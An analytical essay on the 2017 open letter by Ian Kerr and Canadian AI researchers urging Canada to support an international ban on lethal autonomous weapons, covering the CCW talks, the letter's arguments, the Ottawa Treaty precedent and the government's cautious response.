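# Ian Kerr and the 2017 letter from Canadian AI researchers for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons

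## The campaign against autonomous weapons and Canada's position before November 2017

In November 2017 Ian Kerr, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, and four artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Rich Sutton and Doina Precup, addressed an open letter to Prime Minister Justin Trudeau. In the *Call for an International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), they asked Canada to support a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control, and to work with other states on a treaty banning them. Hundreds of other people also signed it. Campaigners, diplomats and lawyers had been arguing over such weapons for about five years by then, and most of the letter's vocabulary came from that argument.

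### What counts as an autonomous weapon

A lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, gave the example of a Predator drone over Iraq in *Dear Prime Minister, we'd like you to join the call*, an article for The Conversation. A pilot at a remote console watches the drone's camera feed, decides that a vehicle belongs to the enemy and fires a Hellfire missile. If a computer replaced the pilot and decided when to fire, the same drone would be an autonomous weapon. Walsh's immediate worry was that the software would not be capable enough to make such decisions correctly. In the longer term, he feared that capable autonomous weapons would upset the balance between states and become weapons of mass destruction.

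The International Committee of the Red Cross's working definition of autonomous weapons, quoted in *Handle with Care* (2023), covers weapons with autonomy in the "critical functions" of selecting a target (searching for, identifying and tracking it) and attacking it. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that definitions of this kind include the close-in guns that most navies have used for decades to shoot down missiles. A sailor normally picks out the incoming missile and fires at it, but when too many arrive at once, the sailor can switch the gun to an automatic mode in which the computer does both. Many loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to hit, also fit the definition. Increasingly autonomous systems have since become common in the war in Ukraine.

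States had not agreed on how broadly to define autonomous weapons when the Canadian researchers wrote their letter in November 2017. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a review by Davis and Verbruggen for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that governments at the UN talks that month disagreed about whether a definition should include weapons already in service, whether it should include defensive systems as well as offensive ones, and whether to separate fully autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones. Some governments thought no fully autonomous weapon existed yet.

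Campaigners had tried to get round this by asking about the people instead of the machine. Kerr and his co-authors adopted the test of meaningful human control, under which people decide whether a target is legitimate and whether to use lethal force. Project Ploughshares, in *Canadians among experts calling for UN action on killer robots* (2017), said more loosely that humans should always be involved in a weapon's critical decisions, such as the decision to kill. The Predator's pilot plainly has such control. The test is harder to apply to an officer who gets five seconds to cancel the computer's choice, or one who draws a box on a map and lets the weapon hunt inside it for an hour. Davis and Verbruggen reported that experts and states in Geneva widely agreed that humans must keep some form of control over the selection of targets, but reached no consensus on what would make it meaningful.

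### The talks in Geneva

The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty from the early 1980s with 125 member states by the end of 2017. States add protocols to the treaty, each of which bans or restricts one type of weapon. By then they had agreed on five, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. The laser protocol mattered most to the campaigners. Chile and Costa Rica both cited it as a precedent when they called for a ban on autonomous weapons in April 2016.

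CCW members decide by consensus. Human Rights Watch observed in *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020) that this allows a few states, or even one, to block an agreement that the majority wants, and that the agreements that pass often contain only what every state will accept. Most of the states at the November 2017 meeting wanted to start work on concrete political and legal responses, but a small number, especially the United States and Russia, thought it was too early. Without consensus on starting that work, the group agreed to meet again.

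From 2014 to 2016 the CCW's members discussed LAWS only in informal meetings of experts. In December 2016 they moved the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which had a formal mandate. Its first tasks were to identify the characteristics of LAWS, work out a definition, and examine how international law applies to them, in particular international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in war. Accountability, ethics, the risk of an arms race and the spread of the weapons to non-state groups were lower on the list. The group was to meet for ten days in 2017, in two sessions. The first was cancelled because some states had not paid their dues and the UN's accounting system required all the money for a meeting in advance. The GGE finally convened on 13 November 2017, under the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, more than a year and a half after the last substantive discussion.

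### Campaigners, researchers and company founders

Nine civil society organisations agreed in New York in October 2012 to set up the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, as Jody Williams, a Nobel peace laureate and one of its founders, recalled in Vice's *The Inevitabilities of Killer Robots*. They launched it in London in April 2013. Mary Wareham, in *The Urgent Need to Retain Human Control of Weapon Systems*, described its goal as a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using weapons that would select and fire on targets without meaningful human control. By November 2017, she was writing that if states could not negotiate a ban within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in Geneva, it might be time to leave "this inconclusive talk shop".

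The Canadian branch of the campaign started in late April 2014, and Kerr announced it in a newspaper column, *Keep Killer Robots Fictional* (2014). That year Clearpath Robotics, from the Waterloo area of Ontario, became the first company to endorse a ban.

AI researchers joined the campaign in large numbers in July 2015 with an open letter, which they released at their field's main international conference. The letter ended with a call for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", as Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* reported. A ban limited to offensive weapons would presumably have let navies keep their missile defences. The researchers mainly feared an arms race in weapons that, unlike nuclear ones, need no costly or rare raw materials, so that every significant military power could mass-produce them cheaply. By August 2017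 more than 20,000 people had signed, including over 3,100 researchers in AI and robotics. Kerr supported the letter within days in a second column, *A Ban On Killer Robots Is The Ethical Choice* (2015).

On 21 August 2017, the day the GGE should have held its first session, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries published the next appeal, *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), which the Future of Life Institute hosts. Walsh had collected the signatures, and Elon Musk was the most famous signatory. The founders warned of a "third revolution in warfare", with wars fought on a larger scale than ever and faster than humans can follow, and of weapons that terrorists could use or hackers could redirect. Four days later, 126 founders from 28 countries had signed, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Company founders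 demand UN action on killer robots*.

The Future of Life Institute's published version of the *Open Letter* lists three Canadian signatories: Bengio, as founder of Element AI and of the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms; Ryan Gariepy, co-founder of Clearpath; and Hinton, as founder of DNNResearch. An earlier copy, in a Dutch archive of official publications, lists only Bengio and Gariepy, and Project Ploughshares named the same two at the time, so Hinton seems to have signed after the release. Gariepy was the first founder to sign, according to his company's announcement, *Clearpath Founder Signs Open Letter* (2017). Bengio explained that using AI in such weapons offended his sense of ethics and would hurt the development of AI's good applications. He wanted the world to treat these weapons as it treats biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

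In their letter, the founders implored governments to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers" but did not specify how. The letter does not mention meaningful human control or contain the word "ban", although Clearpath announced it as a call for a ban and others have often described it that way since. Bengio and Hinton therefore signed a much more definite letter in November than they had in August.

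Nineteen states had endorsed a ban by then, which is why Kerr and his co-authors asked Trudeau to make Canada "the 20th country". The nineteen were Algeria, Argentina, Bolivia, Chile, Costa Rica, Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Ghana, Guatemala, the Holy See, Mexico, Nicaragua, Pakistan, Panama, Peru, Palestine, Venezuela and Zimbabwe. (Brazil, Iraq and Uganda made it 22 before the end of the year.) They included no member of NATO or the G7, and none of the six countries that Wareham listed as investing in weapons with less and less human control: the United States, China, Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United Kingdom. The request was bigger than the number suggests, because Canada would have been the first close military ally of the United States to endorse a ban.

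### Where Canada stood

Canada had supported opening the CCW talks in November 2013. Its June 2017 defence policy, *Strong, Secure, Engaged*, made a single commitment on autonomous weapons. As quoted by Human Rights Watch, it promised that the Canadian Armed Forces would keep "appropriate human involvement" when they use weapons and other systems that can kill. This is close to meaningful human control but requires less, since someone who switches a weapon on and walks away is involved in its use. The policy also left open who judges what is appropriate, and Canada could keep the commitment without supporting a treaty.

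Eleven days before the date on the letter, Canadian diplomats set out the country's views on conventional arms at the UN General Assembly. In Global Affairs Canada's *Thematic Debate Statement on Conventional Weapons* (2017), they celebrated the twentieth anniversary of the landmine ban, repeated their support for the ban on cluster munitions, and called for work to "restrict or ban" weapons that are prone to indiscriminate effects. They were much more reserved about LAWS, saying that Canada would take part in the GGE, that the international community needed a "deeper understanding" of the issues, and that the convention's finances needed repair. They took no position on a ban, and the view that existing law may be enough came later. Project Ploughshares, which wanted a ban, called the government's approach cautious and noted that Canada had asked the GGE for a clearer definition of meaningful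 human control.

The government had been far less cautious about AI research. Its 2017 budget committed $125 million to the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, a national programme built around institutes in Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton. Bengio headed the Montreal institute, Hinton was chief scientific adviser to the Toronto one, and Sutton held a chair at the University of Alberta in Edmonton. Trudeau's AI policy depended on these scientists, who were about to write to him about autonomous weapons.

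### Kerr on handing decisions to machines

Kerr was the only one of the five who was not an AI researcher. He held the Canada Research Chair in Ethics, Law and Technology, with cross-appointments in medicine, philosophy and information studies. Much of his later work concerned what happens when people delegate decisions to machines. He co-edited *Robot Law* (2016) and co-wrote two of its chapters.

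One of these, written with Jason Millar, is about robots that outperform human experts. Sousa e Silva (2016) summarised the problem in a review of *Robot Law*: such machines are "unpredictable by design", yet if a robot gives more accurate medical advice than a doctor, there may be a moral or even a legal duty to rely on it. Millar and Kerr expected human and robot experts to work side by side at first, and considered what should happen when the two disagree. They thought that if someone followed the robot and harm resulted, the cause would be almost impossible to trace, so a court would be unlikely to find anyone liable.

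Kerr did not think this reasoning carried over to weapons. In the 2014 column, he wrote that whether to give up the steering wheel may turn out to be simply a matter of safety and efficacy, which evidence can settle over time. A weapon would first have to pass three tests from IHL: it must tell combatants from civilians (distinction), judge whether the harm to civilians is excessive for the military advantage (proportionality), and understand an operation well enough to know whether force serves a real military purpose (military necessity). Kerr held that robots were nowhere near passing these tests and would not be in the foreseeable future. Progress in AI could overturn this forecast more easily than the rest of his case. He also argued that killer robots would be a bad idea even if they passed, because leaving life-or-death decisions to them crosses a moral line, sending machines in place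 of soldiers makes it easier to go to war, and the machines would act as a "force multiplier" of perceived military needs.

The last of these is the least obvious. It is the subject of Kerr's other chapter, *Asleep at the Switch* (Kerr and Szilagyi, 2016), and the two developed it further in a companion article, *Evitable Conflicts, Inevitable Technologies* (2018). They dispute the idea that IHL is technologically neutral, meaning that the same tests apply to every weapon and that a new weapon does not change those tests.

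Kerr and Szilagyi deny the second half of that. What a commander regards as necessary depends on what is possible, since nobody can need an operation that no army could carry out. When a new technology makes more things possible, more things come to look necessary, an effect they call the technology's "normative pull". Proportionality then shifts as well, because it weighs civilian harm against military advantage, and the technology has increased the advantage. The law therefore permits more destructive force than it did before, even though nobody has amended or broken it.

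In a hypothetical case, fighters hold a few buildings in a crowded district. A commander with only soldiers to send expects to lose thirty of them, decides that the buildings are not worth it, and goes around. With armed robots, the commander would lose only equipment, so clearing the buildings becomes feasible, then part of the plan, and soon necessary to it. Some civilians will die in the assault even if the robots follow IHL perfectly, and a military lawyer will weigh their deaths against an advantage the commander would otherwise have given up. Kerr and Szilagyi put so much weight on the claim that adopting the weapons is not inevitable because, once an army has them, its view of what it needs has already changed.

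In 2015, Williams made a similar-sounding argument about military necessity, that armies would come to think they need the weapons. Kerr and Szilagyi's claim is instead about how much force armies would then think they need.

Defenders of autonomous weapons can answer arguments of this type with a distinction that Schmitt (2013) stressed in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, between an unlawful weapon and the unlawful use of a lawful one. On this view, a commander who exaggerates what is necessary is at fault, and the law already forbids it. This does not fully answer Kerr and Szilagyi, who describe a drift in which every decision stays lawful.

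A better objection is that the drift could just as easily go the other way. IHL also obliges attackers to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, so a technology that makes more precautions feasible makes the law stricter. *The Problem with Killer Robots* (2020) describes proponents' view that a robot, with no life to protect, can take more risks for the sake of bystanders and spend longer gathering information before it uses deadly force. On this view, a frightened soldier who has to shoot first needs more force than a robot does. The article then argues that machines this capable would not need to kill, so lethal ones would violate the principle of necessity. This argument against killer robots and the previous one rest on opposite assumptions about how better technology affects military necessity.

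History also partly supports the objection. Aircraft and guided missiles expanded what armies could do as well, so the argument against robots seems to apply to them too. Kerr and Szilagyi could accept this and reply that earlier weapons had exactly the effect they describe. Who is right depends on whether commanders use the lives and time that robots save to act more cautiously or to carry out more operations, and the text of the law cannot settle that.

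## What the letter asked for and how its authors argued

The letter is only about 500 words long and contains none of Kerr's theory about military necessity. Kerr and the four AI researchers sent copies of the letter, dated 2 November 2017, to the ministers of innovation, foreign affairs, national defence and science, and to Mona Nemer, the government's chief science advisor. Most of the copies went to people responsible for science, which suits a letter that begins by thanking the prime minister for a "remarkable investment" in AI research.

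Kerr probably did most of the writing. *U of O prof, research team call for a federal ban*, an interview with him in the University of Ottawa's student newspaper, The Fulcrum, describes the letter as one he wrote with other researchers, and the authors' media kit lists him as the main contact. Some of his co-authors had ties to industry as well as universities. Hinton signed as an engineering fellow at Google, and Precup led the Montreal branch of DeepMind, Google's sister company, according to BetaKit's *Canadian AI experts urge for global ban on killer robots*.

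### The two requests

Kerr and colleagues asked Canada to announce at the CCW meeting, due to open in Geneva eleven days later, that it supported the call to ban LAWS. They also asked it to commit to working with other states on "a new international agreement that achieves this objective". Canada's delegation could have announced its support in one sentence, but reaching an agreement would have taken years of diplomacy and depended on other countries.

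Both requests concern only foreign policy. In his 2014 column, Kerr had also wanted a national moratorium on the use of killer robots and more openness about how the government reviews new weapons, including the measures it uses to test robots. Canada could have taken both steps alone. The 2017 letter omits them, so the government could have accepted it in full without changing anything in its own armed forces until a treaty existed.

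The authors defined neither LAWS nor meaningful human control. They wrote that LAWS "that remove meaningful human control" over judging targets and using lethal force cross a moral line, but in the next sentence they asked for a ban on LAWS without that qualification. Read strictly, the ban would cover all autonomous weapons, including a navy's missile defences in automatic mode, though the moral claim covers only some. The authors presumably meant the same weapons in both sentences.

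Kerr's own summaries are similarly inconsistent. In the media kit he said that AI must not "target or kill" without meaningful human control. In his article for the Globe and Mail, as Mines Action Canada quotes it, this became "target and kill". The "or" wording seems to rule out software that picks the target and leaves a person to press the button, while the "and" wording might allow it. The authors also did not say whether the ban should cover research and production or only use, how anyone would check compliance, or whether the agreement should be a new CCW protocol or a separate treaty.

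The letter's heading is "An International Ban on the Weaponization of AI", and the authors asked Canada to take a stand "against weaponizing AI". Taken literally, this wording would cover software that steers a missile towards a target a person has chosen, or that ranks possible targets for an officer. But the nineteen states that the authors wanted Canada to join had endorsed a ban only on autonomous weapons. The authors do not seem to have opposed all military AI, since they listed the military, without complaint, among the fields that already use AI products.

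Kerr explained to The Fulcrum why he wanted a treaty. He said the United States had a policy of keeping "appropriate human judgement" in such decisions, but this was a lower threshold than meaningful human control and was "only a policy", which a government can change when it likes. The same goes for the "appropriate human involvement" in Canada's defence policy.

### The arguments in the letter

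The case for a ban depends mainly on a moral line, which the authors stated without arguing for it. Kerr added in the media kit that delegating life-or-death decisions to machines crosses the line "no matter which side builds or uses them". His objection therefore applied to Canada's allies as well as its enemies, however accurate their weapons were.

The authors took their argument about the speed and scale of future wars from the company founders' letter of August 2017, and concluded that "machines—not people—will determine who lives and dies". Speed bears on the moral line because people who cannot follow a battle cannot really control the weapons in it, even if they can switch them off.

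The authors gave no example of the scale of harm, but Scientific American's *Don't Let Robots Pull the Trigger* includes one from Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, who suggested that a single person could release enough tiny armed robots to kill many thousands of people. In 2016, the US Defense Department had demonstrated an unarmed swarm of more than 100 micro drones. Better accuracy would not remove this danger, because a swarm that hits exactly the people its owner wants dead is more dangerous than one that misses.

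The authors also appealed to Canada's reputation, writing that its investment would make it a leader in AI only if the country also took account of the technology's "broader legal, ethical and social implications". Bengio made the same point in the media kit: "Leading in AI also means acting responsibly about it." This is a good argument for acting on ethics, but a government could do that by funding ethics research or writing guidelines, without supporting a ban. Of the four researchers with statements in the kit, only Hinton mentioned a ban. A minister who opposed the treaty could have agreed with Sutton, who called AI "not inherently either good or bad" and said it was up to people to use it wisely, and with Precup, who spoke of a moral obligation to prevent its misuse.

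The authors also appealed to Canada's past, straight after their two requests. They said a ban would let the government "reclaim its position of moral leadership", which it had shown with the Ottawa Treaty against landmines. They reminded Trudeau that Lloyd Axworthy, the foreign minister who started that treaty, had first joined the cabinet under Trudeau's father.

### Kerr's fuller case

In the interview, Kerr gave a reason for distrusting these weapons that is not in the letter. He said the whole point of machine learning is to teach a system to go beyond its initial program. Nobody can list every object that might cross a driverless car's path, so engineers train the car to cope with things they did not foresee. Such a system may always do something that people did not expect or cannot explain, so Kerr thought that letting it decide whether to kill was "kind of like playing Russian roulette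 with people's lives". He had used the comparison in his 2015 column, where he added that efficacy alone can never justify such a gamble, and it appears again in the media kit and the Globe and Mail article.

The comparison proves less than he wanted. Anyone who fires artillery near a village also gambles with the lives of people they cannot see, and international humanitarian law allows this within limits. Soldiers are unpredictable too. An army could also, in principle, test a weapon until it had a fair idea of the odds.

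Kerr needs to explain why gambling on a machine's decision is worse than gambling on a shell's trajectory. He began to do so when he said that machine learning "blurs the distinction between instruments and actors". A steering wheel carries out the driver's intention, but the passenger in a driverless car is hardly driving. A shell is an instrument like the steering wheel, whereas a weapon that picks its own target is closer to an actor, so when it kills someone, nobody may have decided on that death. This objection is more serious, but it would hold whatever the odds were. It is therefore the argument about a moral line again, and the Russian roulette comparison adds little to it.

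Kerr did not want people to read the letter as a prediction of a robot uprising. He told The Fulcrum that the media almost always ran his hundreds of interviews on the subject with a picture of the Terminator, and he begged the paper not to do the same. He thought such pictures turned a policy problem into science fiction. He was concerned about machines that people come to depend on "to our detriment" or that have unintended effects, not about machine consciousness. The hashtag at the top of the university's page for the letter, #BanKillerAI, did little to help him make this point.

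He said most AI researchers believed that dangerous automated weapons were years away, "not even decades". In 2014 he had called killer robots science fiction, but he meant robots able to obey the laws of war. The two statements are compatible, and together they are rather alarming, because armies could have automated weapons long before those weapons could comply with the law.

In the interview, Kerr turned the letter's argument about leadership into one about branding. He wanted the world to know Canada for "responsible AI" and "ethical AI", and said this would be good for business, so nobody had to choose between business and ethics. Earlier in the interview he was less optimistic, saying that Canada's main trading partners wanted to keep their options open and that Canada had to decide whether to align with them or do what was right. This earlier description seems much closer to the choice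 the government faced.

He also compared the researchers to the atomic scientists. In the Globe and Mail article, he wrote that Einstein's early work led to the science behind the atomic bomb, and he told The Fulcrum that Einstein was later a key figure in the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which promoted peaceful uses of the technology. Unlike those scientists, who organised after the bomb existed, Kerr and his co-authors hoped to act before autonomous weapons were developed.

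### The landmine precedent

Axworthy's main innovation was procedural. By the mid-1990s the CCW had agreed to only modest limits on landmines, because the states that used mines most would not accept stricter ones. In October 1996 Axworthy hosted 50 states and 24 observers in Ottawa, and at the close he invited governments to return in fourteen months to sign a complete ban. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes the approach as a partnership with campaigners, a coalition of small and middle powers that already agreed with one another, and a deliberate decision to bypass the UN's consensus rule. On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed. The United States, Russia and China have never joined.

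This makes the landmine treaty an awkward precedent for a letter that "warmly" welcomed the CCW's new expert group and asked Canada to speak up at its meeting. Canada got its landmine ban by negotiating outside the CCW. The letter's wording about a new international agreement would allow for doing that again, but its authors did not propose it or say how long Canada should wait before trying. The campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions each left the CCW after one failed conference, with the cluster munitions campaign moving to a process led by Norway. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* points out that the campaign against killer robots stayed in the CCW for ten years.

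As a treaty, though, the mine ban worked well for a long time. According to Global Rift, 94 countries have destroyed their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all. Some countries outside the treaty also changed their behaviour. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) notes that after the treaty the United States produced no new mines of the banned kind, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until it supplied Ukraine in 2024. The treaty may not explain all of that restraint, but it is the best evidence that a ban without the great powers is worth having.

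Autonomy is much harder to ban than landmines. Canada could count its stockpile of 92,551 mines and destroy it, but autonomy depends on a weapon's software. Two drones can look identical when only one of them waits for a pilot's permission to fire, and an update could quickly turn one into the other. IFSH's *How (not) to stop the killer robots* summarises an argument by the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer that states cannot ban autonomous weapons as a category, as they did with earlier weapons, and should instead require meaningful human control over the critical steps in attacking a target. The letter uses the same standard of human control to identify which weapons to forbid, whereas Rosert and Sauer would make it a duty for the people who use any weapon.

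A landmine is arguably a simple autonomous weapon, since it goes off under whoever steps on it without any decision by the soldier who laid it. It was easy to condemn because it is too simple ever to tell a soldier from a child. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer warn against reusing this argument, because if campaigners object to autonomous weapons for being indiscriminate, the weapons become acceptable once people think they can discriminate. They would put human dignity first, and the letter does something close to this when it appeals to a moral line.

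The landmine campaigners could also point to victims, while in 2017 some governments doubted that a fully autonomous weapon existed. The ban on blinding lasers is a closer precedent on this point, because states agreed on it before anyone had deployed the weapons widely. But Sweden and Switzerland began that effort, and states agreed on the ban inside the CCW, so it was less useful for appealing to a Canadian prime minister.

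The Ottawa Treaty has looked less secure since 2025. ABC News' *Poland and Baltic states recommend leaving antipersonnel land mine treaty* reported that the defence ministers of those countries made the recommendation in March 2025, saying that security on NATO's eastern flank had "fundamentally deteriorated". Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had left by the end of the year, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. Ukraine announced it was suspending the treaty, which the other members said the text does not allow. Abramson adds that in December 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, rescinded the country's limits on where it may use mines.

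Delval and Rogers (2026), in *Legality and Reality*, explain the timing of the withdrawals. Russian minefields helped to blunt Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive, so nobody on the border could dismiss mines as useless. The treaty also forbids a state at war to withdraw until the war ends. Ukraine therefore could not leave, and its neighbours had a reason to leave before a war reached them. Canada said it regretted the withdrawals and blamed Russia for them. It also leads the NATO force in Latvia, so its soldiers may have to fight beside an army that lays mines.

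In *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025), Human Rights Watch objects that the withdrawals needlessly put civilians at risk. According to its *Landmines* (2026), mines killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020.

The mine ban treaty still has some value as a precedent. It has 162 members, and most of them have kept to it for decades. But it held best among states that did not expect to need mines, and the states that left were among those with the most reason to fear an invasion by a country outside it. A ban on autonomous weapons would probably face this problem much earlier, because the major powers were already investing in them when the researchers wrote to Trudeau.

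### Objections and replies

The Fulcrum raised the same problem in its interview with Kerr, asking whether a ban would leave Canada vulnerable if Russia, China and the United States went ahead anyway. Kerr said that people who raise this usually make two claims, that those who obey a ban end up at a disadvantage and that a ban will not stop countries like China and Russia. He answered only the second. Canada bans murder, he said, and murders still happen, yet nobody calls the Criminal Code a failure. He said a law sets a "normative threshold" and provides a trigger for sanctions against those who cross it.

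This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a ban is pointless unless everybody obeys it, but it does not address the military disadvantage. The police protect people who refrain from murder, and the law lets them defend themselves. A country that gives up a useful weapon has no equivalent of the police to protect it. The Criminal Code also applies to people whether or not they agree to it, whereas a treaty binds only the states that join, so a rival that stays out breaks no rule.

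The letter's wording suggests that a ban on weapons without meaningful human control would let Canada keep armed drones, and even AI that finds targets for them, as long as people made the decisions. Canada would give up only the military advantage of removing people from those decisions. That advantage may be very small when an officer has ten minutes to study a video feed, but it could be large when a hundred drones arrive at once or when jamming cuts the link to the pilot. The authors did not try to estimate it, and their own argument about speed implies that it would be large.

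The Logic, a Canadian business news site, interviewed an analyst who thinks the automation of war is inevitable because neither China nor the United States is likely to stop. The analyst still considers international agreements on acceptable use the best practical option.

Another objection is that autonomous weapons might save civilians. Kerr himself had set out the argument in 2014, that robots do not get tired, lose their tempers or want revenge for a dead comrade. Within days of the letter's release, a commentary on the American political site Hot Air (2017) quoted the letter's sentence about the moral line and replied, "Don't be so hasty." It cited the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who argue that a ban would avoid possible risks but cause a real loss by ruling out machines that might fight more humanely.

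Sceptics doubt that the machines would do better than humans. Peter Roberts, a military analyst, says in RUSI's *Autonomous weapons* that anyone who admits that humans make bad decisions should expect AI to make them too, "just faster". Policy Options (2025), a Canadian policy magazine, argues that in Gaza the speed and bias of algorithms amplified mistakes instead of preventing them. This counts against easy optimism, but evidence of how an army used AI in one war cannot show that a slower and better-tested weapon would do worse than frightened soldiers.

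The moral case for requiring a human decision to kill does not depend on whether autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians. But if they would, requiring that decision would mean accepting some extra deaths, and Kerr and his co-authors never said whether they would accept them. They could fairly reply that an army can have most of the precision without the autonomy by letting the machine aim and advise while a person decides. This works except when there is no time for a person to decide, which is also when the military pressure to remove the person is strongest.

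Some states at the CCW worried that a ban would hold back civilian AI research. Erin Hunt of Mines Action Canada answered that the worry was misplaced, since the scientists themselves were asking for a ban in the Canadian letter and a similar one from Australian researchers. Their support is some evidence for her view, because they would have been among the first to suffer from a badly drafted treaty. Kerr's example of chemists and biologists, who oppose the use of their work in weapons and carry on with their research, also supports it. But software that recognises pedestrians is not very different from software that recognises soldiers, and a treaty against "the weaponization of AI" could cast suspicion on both. The authors' narrower request avoids most of this problem, because a rule about who decides to fire applies to the weapon and its crew rather than to the algorithm.

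## The reception and the government's response, 2017 to 2020

### The release

The letter became public on 6 November 2017, four days after its date and a week before the UN's expert group, the GGE, met in Geneva. The Independent counted 216 signatories. The University of Ottawa's *An Open Letter to the Prime Minister of Canada* described them as members of the Canadian research community. The university's page for the letter later showed more than 650 names, so about two thirds signed after the release. Campaigners mostly kept using the figure of 216. In Geneva, Toby Walsh spoke of more than 135 Canadian experts, perhaps because he counted only people working in AI and robotics.

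Walsh had organised a matching letter to the Australian prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, for release at the same time. Its 122 signatories were faculty members in AI and robotics, including about a dozen deans and heads of schools. The announcement from Walsh's university, UNSW (2017), credits Kerr with coordinating the Canadian letter. As Walsh quoted it in The Conversation, the Australian letter makes the same two requests in almost the same words. It also has the line about reclaiming a "position of moral leadership", but cites Australia's work on nuclear non-proliferation instead of the Ottawa Treaty. At least part of the appeal to Canada's past was therefore shared text, although it reads as if it had been written specially for Trudeau.

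Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2017) dates the media's interest in the Geneva meeting from the publication of the two letters. The Guardian covered both on 6 November, the day Kerr's own article appeared in the Globe and Mail. Newsweek, Mashable, the Ottawa Citizen and the Russian broadcaster RT followed the next day. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots collected at least 369 articles about that month's meetings, 161 of them in English. The letters were only part of the reason for this coverage. Wareham thought the main attraction was *Slaughterbots*, a film of under eight minutes about swarms of tiny armed drones. The Future of Life Institute produced it, and Stuart Russell showed it at a campaign event in Geneva on 13 November.

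Paul Hannon, the executive director of Mines Action Canada, took the Canadian letter as evidence that the country's AI community wanted leadership from its government. He went further than the letter by asking Canada to lead the process towards a ban. On 15 November, Mines Action Canada told the GGE about the scientists' support. Hannon's colleague Erin Hunt thought this support should calm diplomats' fears for civilian AI research. Sean Legassick of DeepMind said that his company also supported a ban, and Algeria pointed out that the ban on blinding lasers had not harmed the civilian laser industry.

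Winning this argument was probably useful, but the governments that opposed a ban that week mostly relied on other arguments. The United States and the United Kingdom said it was too early for a ban. Israel called the weapons futuristic, and both Israel and the United States claimed that the weapons might reduce harm to civilians. Reassurance from AI researchers about the effect on research might therefore not have changed the position of any of the three governments.

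### Canada at the November 2017 meeting

Kerr and his co-authors wanted Canada to use this meeting to become the 20th country to support a ban. Brazil and Iraq both endorsed a ban on the first day, before Canada spoke, so Canada could no longer be the 20th.

Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous* (2017) lists two Canadian speeches, on 15 and 16 November. The first lasted three minutes and sixteen seconds, according to the United Nations' timed log of the session, *Group of Governmental Experts of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW* (2017). Ray Acheson, who reported on the talks for Reaching Critical Will, summarised the speech in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* (2017). Canada repeated the commitment to "appropriate human involvement" from its defence policy and raised the lack of women's voices at expert meetings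 like this one.

The next day, according to *In pursuit of the unizonk* (Acheson, 2017), Canada said that states should improve their legal reviews, which are their checks on whether a new weapon is lawful. It wanted the group to focus on how IHL and human rights law apply to autonomous weapons. It again raised the representation of women, and it supported two weeks of talks in 2018.

Canada therefore met neither request. Acheson's summaries do not include it among the states that wanted a ban or a legally binding instrument, or among those that preferred a political declaration, the weaker option that France and Germany had proposed. The summaries are not complete records, but the campaign's list of 22 states in favour of a ban, updated in February 2018, also leaves Canada out.

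Canada did not join the opponents either, and seems to have avoided the question. Israel, Russia, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States restated their opposition to a ban, and Australia called one premature ten days after its own researchers had asked for it. Canada had also not submitted a working paper, although Belgium, the Netherlands and Switzerland had, and none of them is a major military power.

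The phrase "human involvement" appeared again in a draft report that the group's chair, Amandeep Singh Gill, circulated. Brazil objected that the phrase prejudged the debate about human control. Gill replied that he had been trying to avoid all the terms states had proposed. If the chair could use Canada's wording as a neutral term, that wording cannot have committed Canada to much.

Canada's position on the length of the talks was also modest. It supported two weeks, while the campaign had asked for at least four, and Ireland, New Zealand and two other states called two weeks the minimum. States agreed on ten days. Wareham attributed the lack of support for more time mainly to worries about money, which is easy to believe given the group's financial troubles that year.

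This shows little about how the government had received the letter. Eleven days had passed since the letter was dated and only a week since its release, which gave the foreign and defence ministries very little time to agree on a ban. The second request, to work with other states on a treaty, had no deadline, so Canada could have taken it up at any point in the following months.

### The wait for an answer

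In April 2018 Hannon told the GGE that the Canadian experts were "still waiting for a response from the government of Canada". He also mentioned a similar letter from Belgium (Hannon 2018). At the November meeting, the Belgian government had supported a political declaration that might lead to a code of conduct, which was further than Canada had gone.

Hannon also tried to use the government's enthusiasm for AI. Two weeks earlier, the G7 innovation ministers had issued a statement on AI in which they spoke of increasing trust in the technology and encouraged research on its ethics. Kerr and his co-authors had copied Canada's innovation minister, Navdeep Bains, among others, on their letter. Hannon quoted the ministers' wish to prevent misuse of AI "that could cause harm" and argued that responsible AI had to include responsibility for decisions to use weapons. The link is reasonable, but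 a government could sign a statement about trust and ethics without taking any view on weapons.

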